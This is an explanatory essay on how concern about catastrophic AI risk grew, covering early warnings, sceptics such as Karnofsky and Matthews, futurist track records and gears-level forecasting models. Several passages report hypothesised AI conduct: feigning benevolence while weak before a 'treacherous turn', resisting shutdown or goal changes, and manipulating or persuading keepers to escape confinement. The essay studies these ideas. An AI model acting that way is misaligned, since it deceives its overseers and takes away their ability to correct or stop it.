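# How concern about catastrophic risk from AI became mainstream, and how the early forecasts fared

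## What were the early warnings, and who gave them?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems could kill a large part of humanity or do damage on a comparable scale. Writers have raised it since the nineteenth century, but for most of that time almost nobody studied it. When Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher at a small Californian non-profit called the Singularity Institute, drafted a chapter on it for a book about global disasters, he reported that he could find no major works to cite. In 2023, leading AI scientists and company executives signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, saw this as a significant increase in coordinated concern.

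### The terms

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a large part of humanity or do comparable damage, such as an engineered virus able to kill two billion people. An existential risk is the extreme case, a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, such as an asteroid large enough to leave no survivors. In 2001 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe, in Yudkowsky's paraphrase, as one that permanently extinguishes Earth-originating intelligent life or destroys a part of its potential. The virus might not meet that definition if the survivors could rebuild.

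Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A single system that could do the work of tax accountants, structural engineers and most other office professionals would qualify. A program that only plays chess is too narrow, however well it plays. Forecasters define AGI differently, so a predicted date for it means little without the forecaster's definition. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, from physics to diplomacy.

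An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its makers did not intend. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) gave an early fictional example, in which machines instructed to guard men from harm interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise the people who resist. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early thinking about danger from AI, lists the story as an early treatment of how hard it is to put human values into a rule.

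Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. For example, a system trying to prove a theorem and a system trying to sell shoes would both get further with more computers and money, and neither would reach its goal if somebody switched it off.

### From Turing to the mailing lists

The worry is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and recommended destroying all of them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots kill every human but one.

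The people who built the theory of computing turned the idea from fiction into a serious warning. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning from the same year, in which Turing thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of a different problem, which Critch and Russell summarise as the difficulty of making sure that "the purpose put into the machine" matched what people really wanted. This problem is now commonly called misalignment.

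I. J. Good, a statistician, former Bletchley Park codebreaker and friend of Turing's, returned to the subject for more than twenty years. In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 he was proposing an association to study the matter, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He did not trust the off switch, because a clever machine could recommend who should operate it and suggest good pay for them. It could choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

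Novelists also explored the idea, as in Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a program spreads through computer networks, improves its own intelligence, gathers resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser concluded from such cases that the idea developed as it passed from person to person, rather than coming all at once to a few great men. By 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was arguing that physical confinement would also fail, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them advice that would also free it.

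Through all this, nobody had worked on the subject steadily. That began to change on the Extropians mailing list, started in 1991, where Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel tried out ideas they later published. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an attempt to describe the design of an AI with benevolent goals. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Singularity Institute held a public conference, the Singularity Summit, every year from 2006 to 2012, and gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor. In the same period, a community that discussed reasoning, probability and AI formed around the new blog Overcoming Bias and the new forum LessWrong. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after the 2012 summit.

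### The community around 2010

The Singularity Institute and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute were at the centre of the early warnings. Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman and a handful of visiting fellows were at the first, and Bostrom directed the second. Several other people moved between the two or had ties to them: Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at the Oxford institute; the computer scientist Steve Omohundro; and Goertzel, who chaired the AGI company Novamente and had founded the AGI conference series. The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument a full academic treatment in *The Singularity*.

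The members' own remarks give the best idea of the group's size. In 2006 Yudkowsky called the researchers, grantmakers and philanthropists who dealt with existential risks of every kind a "presently tiny" group. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues admitted that their institute was too small to do all the research they thought necessary and hoped to "get the ball rolling". They recommended six works by four people, and Bostrom had written three of the works. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky thanked thirteen people for comments, including Bostrom, Hanson and Goertzel. This evidence is incomplete, but it suggests that largely the same people wrote, read and criticized the work.

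The 2010 statement is also the plainest record of what the institute believed at the time. The institute did not claim to know when powerful AI would arrive, but it suspected that the obstacle was software and that progress would need new insight, not just faster chips. It dismissed the "robot rebellion" of science fiction because it saw no reason for a machine to resent its low status. It thought the danger came from indifference, because human survival takes resources and an AI might have other uses for them. Such an AI might feign benevolence while it was weak, because people would otherwise destroy it before it could pursue its goals. The institute proposed research into AI whose goals stay stable as it rewrites itself, into the emulation of human brains, into models of how AI might develop, and into better institutions. It was sceptical of a restrictive global treaty because it thought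 the benefits of AI would make one hard to enforce.

Members of the circle disagreed with one another. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length on Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could rapidly go from modest ability to overwhelming power by improving itself, which they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected improvements to spread through an economy of many competing systems, with none pulling far ahead. The institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. In January 2012 Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, opened the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a published exchange with Goertzel, by noting that they seemed to agree that humanity was on a risky course but disagreed about much else.

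Some of the same people and institutions also worried about engineered pandemics. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković and for which Yudkowsky wrote his chapter, also has chapters on plagues and biotechnology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had grouped genetic engineering with robotics and nanotechnology in a widely read essay of 2000, and had suggested restricting all three. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened a few years after the period described here, grouped the two dangers together from the start. The centre's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* refers to threats to the species "from biotechnology to artificial intelligence". In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had conceded that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but he thought a deadly virus or some other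 disaster would come sooner or later, and that a culture without such machines would be less able to survive it.

### What four texts claimed

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mostly a theory of how the brain might work and how a machine might copy it, but later writers quote only a few sentences from it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The warning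 is in that proviso, but Good was not arguing against building the machine. He opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of one.

In his 2006 draft, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that the usual way people predict behaviour fails for AI. People predict what others will do by imagining themselves in their place, which works because all humans have nearly the same mental machinery. AI covers a far wider range of possible minds, so the method fails without people noticing. Yudkowsky applied this criticism to optimists and pessimists alike. People who argue that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity, and people who argue that it could cure diseases, both skip the question of whether it would be motivated to. He called this error the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after an imaginary futurist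 who reasons that superintelligences could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of them.

From there he argued that the task was to choose and build a system whose good effects one could vouch for in advance, which he called "Friendly AI". He described two ways to fail. In a philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing, so that success would not help anybody. In a technical failure, the code does something other than what they think. His example of technical failure was a proposal to train a machine to recognise human happiness from smiling faces and then make that its goal. While the machine was weak, it would please people, because it could produce smiles no other way. Once it was powerful enough, it might instead fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, which would satisfy the same trained recogniser. He thought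 disaster was likely to come about if researchers piled up working algorithms without deeply understanding the whole and trusted the result to be friendly. He compared the early faith in neural networks, the layered systems of simple units that learn from examples, to alchemy.

Yudkowsky also expected AI to improve itself rapidly, and compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago built up layer by layer in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if each fission sets off fewer than one further fission on average, and grows if it sets off more than one. Likewise, he wrote, there is a huge difference between a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. Within the analogy, the first chain stops after a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 improvements, while the second can grow without limit. Steady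 work by human researchers could therefore lead to a sudden leap in an AI's abilities. He warned that an AI that made such a leap without the right goals could kill people without hating them, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He gave equal weight to AI's potential benefits, and held that a well-made AI might be the best defence against every other existential risk.

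Omohundro presented *The Basic AI Drives* at the first AGI conference, in Memphis in March 2008. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still be harmful. He claimed that certain "drives" would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

Omohundro argued that a system that seeks a goal will do better if it understands and improves its own workings, so it will tend to do both. A system that improves itself has reason to make its goals precise and to express them as what economists call a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. It will then try to raise the score. Changing the utility function would leave a future version of the system working for something else, which counts as a loss under the present function, so almost all systems will protect it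 from modification. They will also guard against corruption of whatever measures the score. A system also has reason to protect itself, because damage would lower the score, and to acquire resources, because more of them would usually raise it. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to alter their own utility functions. He concluded that designers would have to work against these tendencies on purpose, but not that AI must be harmful.

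Bostrom brought these strands together in *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced them to a general readership. Reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015) described three parts that match its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The paths are possible routes to superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. They include AI and the computer emulation of a human brain. Bostrom's case for danger combines three claims. First, the first superintelligence might gain so large a lead that it could shape the future without effective opposition. Second, its final goal could be almost anything, because intelligence and goals vary independently. A very capable system might have making paperclips as its only goal. Third, whatever its goal, it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit and to prevent interference,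 a tendency called instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued that if all three claims hold, catastrophe is plausibly the default outcome, the one to expect unless people work deliberately to avoid it.

Bostrom also argued that testing might not reveal the problem. An AI with bad goals would behave well while it was weak, to avoid being corrected, and would act on its real goals only once it was strong. He called this the treacherous turn. His strategies involved either limiting what a system can do or shaping its goals, and he put more hope in the second approach. Much of his argument was already in his earlier paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that the result should be thought of as an agent that makes its own plans and lacks humanlike motives.

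### Arguments, dates and probabilities

Readers of these texts easily confuse arguments that something could happen, forecasts of when it will happen, and estimates of how likely a disaster is. Each kind of claim has to be judged on different evidence.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro argued that systems of a certain kind would tend to behave in particular ways, but he gave no year for their arrival and no odds of catastrophe. The passage of time alone therefore can't show whether he was right. A critic can look for a faulty step in the argument, or point to an advanced system that lacks these tendencies even though nobody removed them.

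Good's paper contains both an argument and a dated forecast, which Vinge quoted together in *Technological Singularity*. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion, and forecast that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. The year 2000 could test only the forecast, because the argument just describes what would follow if such a machine existed. Even the forecast was loose, since "more probable than not" could mean a 51 per cent chance, and a person who gives events that chance should expect nearly half of them not to happen. Bostrom's "days rather than years" is a length of time counted from an event to which he attached no date.

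Expecting superintelligence soon and thinking disaster likely are separate beliefs, though the same people often hold both. The probability of disaster also depends on whether superintelligence would have dangerous goals and whether it would escape control. Someone who thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century, a 40 per cent chance of having dangerous goals if it arrives, and a 50 per cent chance of escaping control if its goals are dangerous should put the risk at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Someone else could be certain that superintelligence will arrive within ten years but put the risk lower, because they think its goals will be easy to get right.

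The early writers gave few numbers of this last kind. Yudkowsky pointed out that AI has no actuarial record like the one for asteroid strikes. He called sharp jumps in intelligence likely and declined to give narrow confidence intervals. In 2010 he and his colleagues wrote that predicting a good or bad outcome was not their job, because trying to change the outcome would be pointless if it were already settled. They argued for starting work because the stakes were large and the timing was uncertain. Good had reasoned the same way in 1970. He wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about it.

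## Why did most experts dismiss the warnings?

Most AI researchers who encountered these arguments before about 2015 saw no reason to act on them. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, asked a panel of experts whether people might lose control of intelligent computers. The panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and expressed "overall skepticism" about the explosion and any large-scale loss of control, as Yampolskiy (2021) recounts in *AI Risk Skepticism*.

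Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is real, listed more than thirty objections, ranging from the claim that superintelligence is impossible to the claim that people can always turn it off. He attributed some of them to bias and conflicts of interest, and compared the people who made them to climate change deniers. The comparison is unfair because climate scientists have measurements, whereas Yampolskiy invoked a consensus among AI safety researchers, who presumably chose the field because they already took the danger seriously. He conceded that the evidence about superintelligence was weaker, because no such system exists to test.

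### Too distant, too speculative, a distraction

Many sceptics thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared fearing it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) reports that he also thought the future too uncertain for such concerns to mean much, and preferred to focus on immediate, better-defined problems. According to a reply quoted in the survey, companies and universities were already spending heavily on more capable AI, while nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars. The reply offered a closer comparison, a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe.

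That reply addresses the analogy but not Ng's estimate of how far away AGI was. A better reply is that nobody knew how long the safety research would take either. If AGI was forty years away, waiting was sensible if the research needed ten years, but the field was already late if it needed fifty.

The computer scientist Michael Littman made a narrower objection in a 2015 interview. He thought designing specific safeguards was like engineering airbags before anybody had thought of cars, though he had nothing against raising awareness or mapping out the possibilities. His objection applied particularly to the Singularity Institute, which was working on the goals of a kind of machine that nobody knew how to build.

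Other critics said the arguments were philosophy without evidence, a common response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, said that every doomsday scenario depends on a long sequence of if-then steps, and that a failure at any point "would negate the apocalypse". He was right that each uncertain step makes a scenario less likely. Five steps that are each 80 per cent likely, given the ones before, have a combined probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. But a one-in-three chance of catastrophe is still high enough to worry about, and if there are several routes to disaster, a failed step in one doesn't prevent the others.

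Some critics also thought that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already doing, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy. This objection is about where money and attention should go. It could be right even if the danger were real, and it isn't evidence either way. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether the distraction happens.

### Karnofsky's critique

The most thorough critic was Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he called AI's risks and potential benefits enormous and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think the Singularity Institute was a good use of donors' money. He gave his reasons at length two years later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

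Karnofsky supposed that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AI and had a formal argument that its goals were friendly, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on. The argument might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might not match what people want. The AI might also have a false picture of the world that became apparent only after it had made large changes. In his experience, complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

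Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and reports the answer, while an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool, that AGI probably could too, and that this would be far safer. He thought the institute assumed that AGI must be an agent. He pointed out that Omohundro's paper on AI drives defined an AI as something that has goals and acts in the world to accomplish them, which made every AI an agent by definition.

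He also thought the institute's scenario was much more specific than it looked. It required a sudden jump to AGI, but specialised programs might first change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He estimated a chance of over 90 per cent that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

The rest of the critique was about the organisation, which had few impressive endorsements and no clear way of measuring its progress. In 2009 it had also lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Some supporters told Karnofsky that it deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because the stakes were so high. He rejected that argument, and noted that Yudkowsky and other prominent people at the institute rejected it too. He still considered reducing extinction risks a promising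 cause for philanthropy.

Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, accepted that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in the institute's writing. Yudkowsky disputed the complaint about tools, replying that the mathematics of a safe tool would not be much easier to get right than that of a safe agent. One of Karnofsky's readers, a system administrator, said that whenever he had a program that answered a question reliably, he gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible. If he was typical, people would turn safe tools into agents to save work.

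### What the experts' silence was worth

Karnofsky based his critique on the assumption that an important subject would have a community of qualified people studying it. If they did not endorse the institute, he believed, they probably had strong counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to publish. He later abandoned this belief and explained why in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation that had grown out of GiveWell.

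In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for rejecting them. When *Superintelligence* came out, he thought its message was much the same as the institute's, and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's main textbook, agreed that matching an AI's goals to human values was a real problem. Friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool argument against it. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he decided that there was no hidden refutation and that no academic field had taken responsibility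 for the question.

Technical developments had also weakened his tool argument. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, seemed to make useful agents easier to build than useful tools. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, produced systems whose workings people could not easily inspect, whereas he had expected a tool to show its reasoning.

None of this proved that the danger was real, and he cautioned, in a piece published by Open Philanthropy, that the matter was far from settled. Some of his evidence was second-hand. He shared a house with a former researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute, though he thought his changing social circle had been a minor influence.

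The fear of looking unserious was reasonable. Yampolskiy collected the terms critics had used for the worry and the people who held it, including "crypto-religious", "paranoid", "luddite" and "AI weenies". One machine-learning researcher who worked on AI safety remembers that by about 2016 politeness had mostly replaced open mockery. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would say that was cool, name their own specialities, and show no further interest. He felt they thought he was in a cult. Researchers in the newer field of deep learning also dismissed Russell, despite his seniority, as a representative of an older kind of AI.

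This affects how much the experts' silence should have counted against the warnings. Silence is evidence against an argument only if it is more likely when the argument is bad than when it is good. Someone might give the warnings a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and expect experts to keep quiet 90 per cent of the time if the warnings are unsound. If experts would keep quiet only 20 per cent of the time when the warnings were sound, their silence should cut that person's confidence to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 per cent. But if embarrassment and lack of interest would keep experts quiet 80 per cent of the time even when the warnings were sound, confidence should fall only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9), or about 47 per cent. Karnofsky started out near the first case and moved towards the second. The 2009 panel deserves more weight than silence, since its members had at least reviewed the arguments.

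### Matthews in 2015 and 2026

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, followed a similar path but took much longer. In the summer of 2015 he went to a California conference on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. He knew the movement mainly for malaria nets and campaigns to get hens out of cages, and was surprised that most people there wanted to talk about AI.

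The article Matthews wrote afterwards attacked the arithmetic he had heard there. Attendees had told him that even a tiny reduction in the risk from AI outweighed all work on global poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future (reprinted in Ball, 2021, *My expected value is bigger than yours*). On that figure, lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10³⁰ would save 10²² lives on average, more than a trillion times the present population of the Earth. Matthews objected that the same logic could justify "just about anything". He also reported that people who reasoned this way called ending world poverty a "rounding error" (quoted in Philanthropy Daily, 2015).

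Matthews also questioned the effective altruism movement's motives, writing that its ideas increasingly "reflect the class position and interests of the movement's members", according to the extract in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). In his view, computer scientists had persuaded one another that the world most needed computer science. Some effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement had always challenged received wisdom, though they urged members to take his criticisms seriously. In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, an admirer of his earlier work complained that factual errors and thin background research had compromised major parts of his argument.

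In April 2026, Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong. His mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. He did not mean that he should have adopted every view he heard at the conference, since the people there disagreed with one another and still do. Several people he met there went on to do important work on AI. Chris Olah, for example, more or less founded the study of what goes on inside neural networks and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

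Matthews blames two rules of thumb. One was that a serious danger would have alarmed serious institutions. He had expected computer scientists to issue joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers to prepare for a shock. He now thinks such institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or have less reason to try. The other was a distaste for anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine able to outwit people required too many leaps of imagination.

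The first rule was already doubtful when Matthews applied it. Russell sat on the conference's main panel, so at least one eminent computer scientist was worried. But Matthews was right that the community was small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, and Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research in the area.

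Matthews withdrew less than his title suggests, since he did not take back his objection to multiplying tiny probabilities by vast populations. The objection was a fair answer to the people who had used that argument on him, but not to the leading researchers. Karnofsky found that staff at the two institutes generally argued for probabilities of at least 1 or 10 per cent.

His new rule also calls for caution. He now gives much more trust to the people who predicted transformative AI over a decade ago, though he still doubts some of their predictions, such as economic growth of 30 per cent a year. But he picked out this community because it was right about something large, and he has not compared it with other small groups whose equally strange predictions were wrong. He also works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), which has funded work on AI risk for years, so he is not a neutral judge,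 though that doesn't make him wrong.

Readers objected to the retraction on different grounds. One granted that the AI safety community had been right about the pace of AI, and called this a huge change in his view, but doubted that its work had achieved much. He argued that films such as *The Terminator* had already made the danger familiar, that companies had commercial reasons to make their products reliable and find out how they worked, and that the money would have done more good if spent on malaria nets. Another reader suggested that the early warnings might have done harm by getting future heads of AI companies interested in the technology, which started the race sooner. Defenders pointed to the government institutes and independent testing bodies that the movement had helped to staff. The objections don't undermine Matthews's main admission, because a forecast can be accurate even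 if the forecasters' work did no good.

### How often futurists are right

The distaste for futurism rests on a respectable rule that people who make bold predictions about distant technology are usually wrong. Applying this rule is a form of reference-class forecasting, which means predicting a case from how often similar past cases turned out a certain way. The method depends on knowing how past predictions fared, and people who have scored them disagree.

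Karnofsky (2022) commissioned a study of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, for *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions. The research group Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and scored hundreds of predictions for accuracy and difficulty. Karnofsky counted only those that looked at least thirty years ahead. Dan Luu judged futurists more harshly in *Futurist predictions*. He took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored those whose predictions were clear enough and old enough to check. He then added, from memory, a few people whose records he thought were good.

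| Forecaster | Share judged correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | about 50% | Karnofsky |
| Arthur C. Clarke | about 50% | Karnofsky |
| Robert Heinlein | about 35% | Karnofsky |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | 10% | Luu |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | 7% | Luu |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | 3% | Luu |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | 50% | Luu |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | 100% | Luu |

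The percentages depend heavily on who scores the predictions and which ones they choose. Kurzweil has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were right, but Luu checked the list behind that claim and got 7 per cent. Volunteers scored a different set, Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* treated even a true rate of 30 per cent as much better than chance, because the predictions were not simple yes-or-no guesses, and called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". In *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a critic complained that Luu judged track records very differently from how the critic would. The difficulty of the predictions matters as much as the strictness of the scorer. Caplan got everything right mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones, and Heinlein got credit for predicting that there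 would be no time travel. Karnofsky admitted that no benchmark exists for a good score, and he had a stake in the answer because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history.

Luu's explanation of why futurists fail is more useful than his percentages. He says the poor predictors applied one big idea to every subject, knew little about the details, and did not study their past errors. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu put the actual gain in the United States at 0.2 years per year. The more accurate predictors mostly had deep knowledge of their field.

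The early AI warnings fit this description only in part. The intelligence explosion was one big idea, and some of its advocates knew little about how engineers built AI systems. The Singularity Institute also made a bold forecast in 2001, guessing that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020. By 2012 it was more cautious, and Karnofsky summarised its view as some chance of AGI in the next 20 to 100 years. The futurists' bad record with dates counts heavily against the first forecast, but much less against the second, because its range is so wide. The Extropians, whose mailing list Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used, are a closer comparison than the futurists. Matthews himself cites Maxwell Tabarrok's account of them as a case of this kind of speculation "going badly wrong".

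Even the harshest scores for past forecasts do not justify ignoring the subject. Karnofsky argued that forecasts of transformative AI would deserve attention even if they were no better than Heinlein's. Someone who used Luu's 7 per cent as a rough starting point for the chance of AI's arrival would still have had a large risk to think about, although a hit rate for predictions about gadgets and space travel is not the probability of an AI catastrophe.

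### Which reasons were sound at the time

In 2015 it was reasonable to doubt that advanced AI was close. Neither OpenAI nor the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, existed yet, and most computer scientists did not expect deep learning to get as far as it has. It was also reasonable to think the Singularity Institute was badly run in 2012, and to distrust any plan that had to work the first time without a test. Karnofsky's tool argument was fair in 2012, when nearly all software worked as he described.

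These were reasons for giving the warnings a low probability, or for donating elsewhere. Many people treated them as reasons not to look into the subject at all, which does not follow when the possible harm is so large. The weakest reason was that no important institution seemed worried, because a sceptic could find out what the silence meant by asking AI researchers what was wrong with the argument. Karnofsky asked and had his answer by early 2015, months before Matthews published his article that August.

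## What is a gears-level model, and how did the best-known one perform?

Members of the LessWrong forum use the term "gears-level model" for one that sets out what drives progress in AI and puts a number on each cause, so that other people can check the numbers. Such a model gives reasons to expect AGI in one decade rather than another, whereas a track record can only help people decide how far to trust a forecaster.

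The best-known gears-level model for AI comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Then she estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her middle estimate was about 2050, which many forecasters now think is too late. Because the model has separate parts, forecasters can look for the parts that were wrong.

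### Gears in a box

The term comes from Valentine's *Gears in understanding* (2017), a LessWrong post that starts with an opaque box with a gear at each end. The question is which way the right-hand gear will turn when someone turns the left-hand one anticlockwise. Either answer is plausible while the box is shut, but anyone who opens it can trace how the gears connect and see that only one answer is possible.

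Valentine proposed three tests of how geared a model is. If the model is wrong, how much can people learn from the failure? Could the model be right if one of its parts were different? If somebody forgot one part, could they work it out from the rest?

A pupil adding 25 and 18 might carry the 1 only because the teacher said to. That pupil will get 43 but do badly on all three tests. If counting real tokens gave a different total, the pupil could conclude only that the method doesn't work on tokens. A pupil who knows that the 1 stands for a ten would suspect a miscount, and could work out the rule again after forgetting it.

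Models can have more or fewer gears, and Valentine added that a model with many gears can still be inaccurate.

John Wentworth's *Gears vs Behavior* (2019) defined a gears-level model more strictly, as one that makes predictions about the inside of a system that could be false even if every prediction about its outward behaviour came true. Wentworth imagined a contest in which hundreds of teams get a huge set of measurements from a gearbox and train software to predict the wheel's motion from the crank's. The winning program is very accurate, but it can't be used to tell whether the box has three gears or five. If the box has a switch that disconnects the gears, and nobody has ever flipped it, the program's predictions will be wrong the first time somebody does.

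His real example was the Phillips curve. Almost a century of economic data showed low unemployment when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment low forever by printing money. When central banks pursued more inflation in the 1970s, people came to expect it, and inflation and unemployment were both high for several years. The economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted that the pattern would break down, using simple models of what individual people expect and decide.

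### When each method should win

Extending a trend, as users of the Phillips curve did, takes little effort and is often accurate, but it needs plenty of data and a system that stays the same. Building a gears-level model takes more work. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* (2019), Wentworth compared such models to machinery that a firm buys only if it will use it repeatedly. Someone who has to cross a maze once may as well try paths until one works, but it makes sense to study the walls before crossing it fifty times from different starting points.

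He also warned against throwing away knowledge just because nobody can explain it. South American growers prepared manioc, a root crop, in an elaborate way with no apparent purpose. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the preparation, and people who ate a lot of it fell ill from its cyanide.

Reference-class forecasting should be more accurate than a gears-level model when there are many similar past cases and the forecaster knows little about what makes the current one different. A builder, for example, should estimate how long a kitchen will take from how long the last twenty took. AGI has no comparable set of past cases, so a forecaster could choose futurists' predictions, new technologies, or earlier AGI forecasts as the reference class, and would get a different answer from each.

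The value of an expert poll depends on what the experts have seen. In Valentine's post, a man called Joe looks into the closed box and reports that the right-hand gear will turn clockwise. His report is good evidence, and more witnesses would strengthen it. But if somebody opens the lid and the gears clearly appear to turn the other way, either all the witnesses are wrong or that person has misread the gears, however many witnesses there are. Polls should therefore be the better guide when the experts have examined the question and the person asking has not. Karnofsky's enquiries before 2015 suggested that most AI researchers had not examined it.

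Gears-level models have the advantage when conditions are changing, past cases are few, and people can measure the parts separately. AGI fits all three criteria fairly well. It has no precedent, and people can look up some of the parts, such as chip prices.

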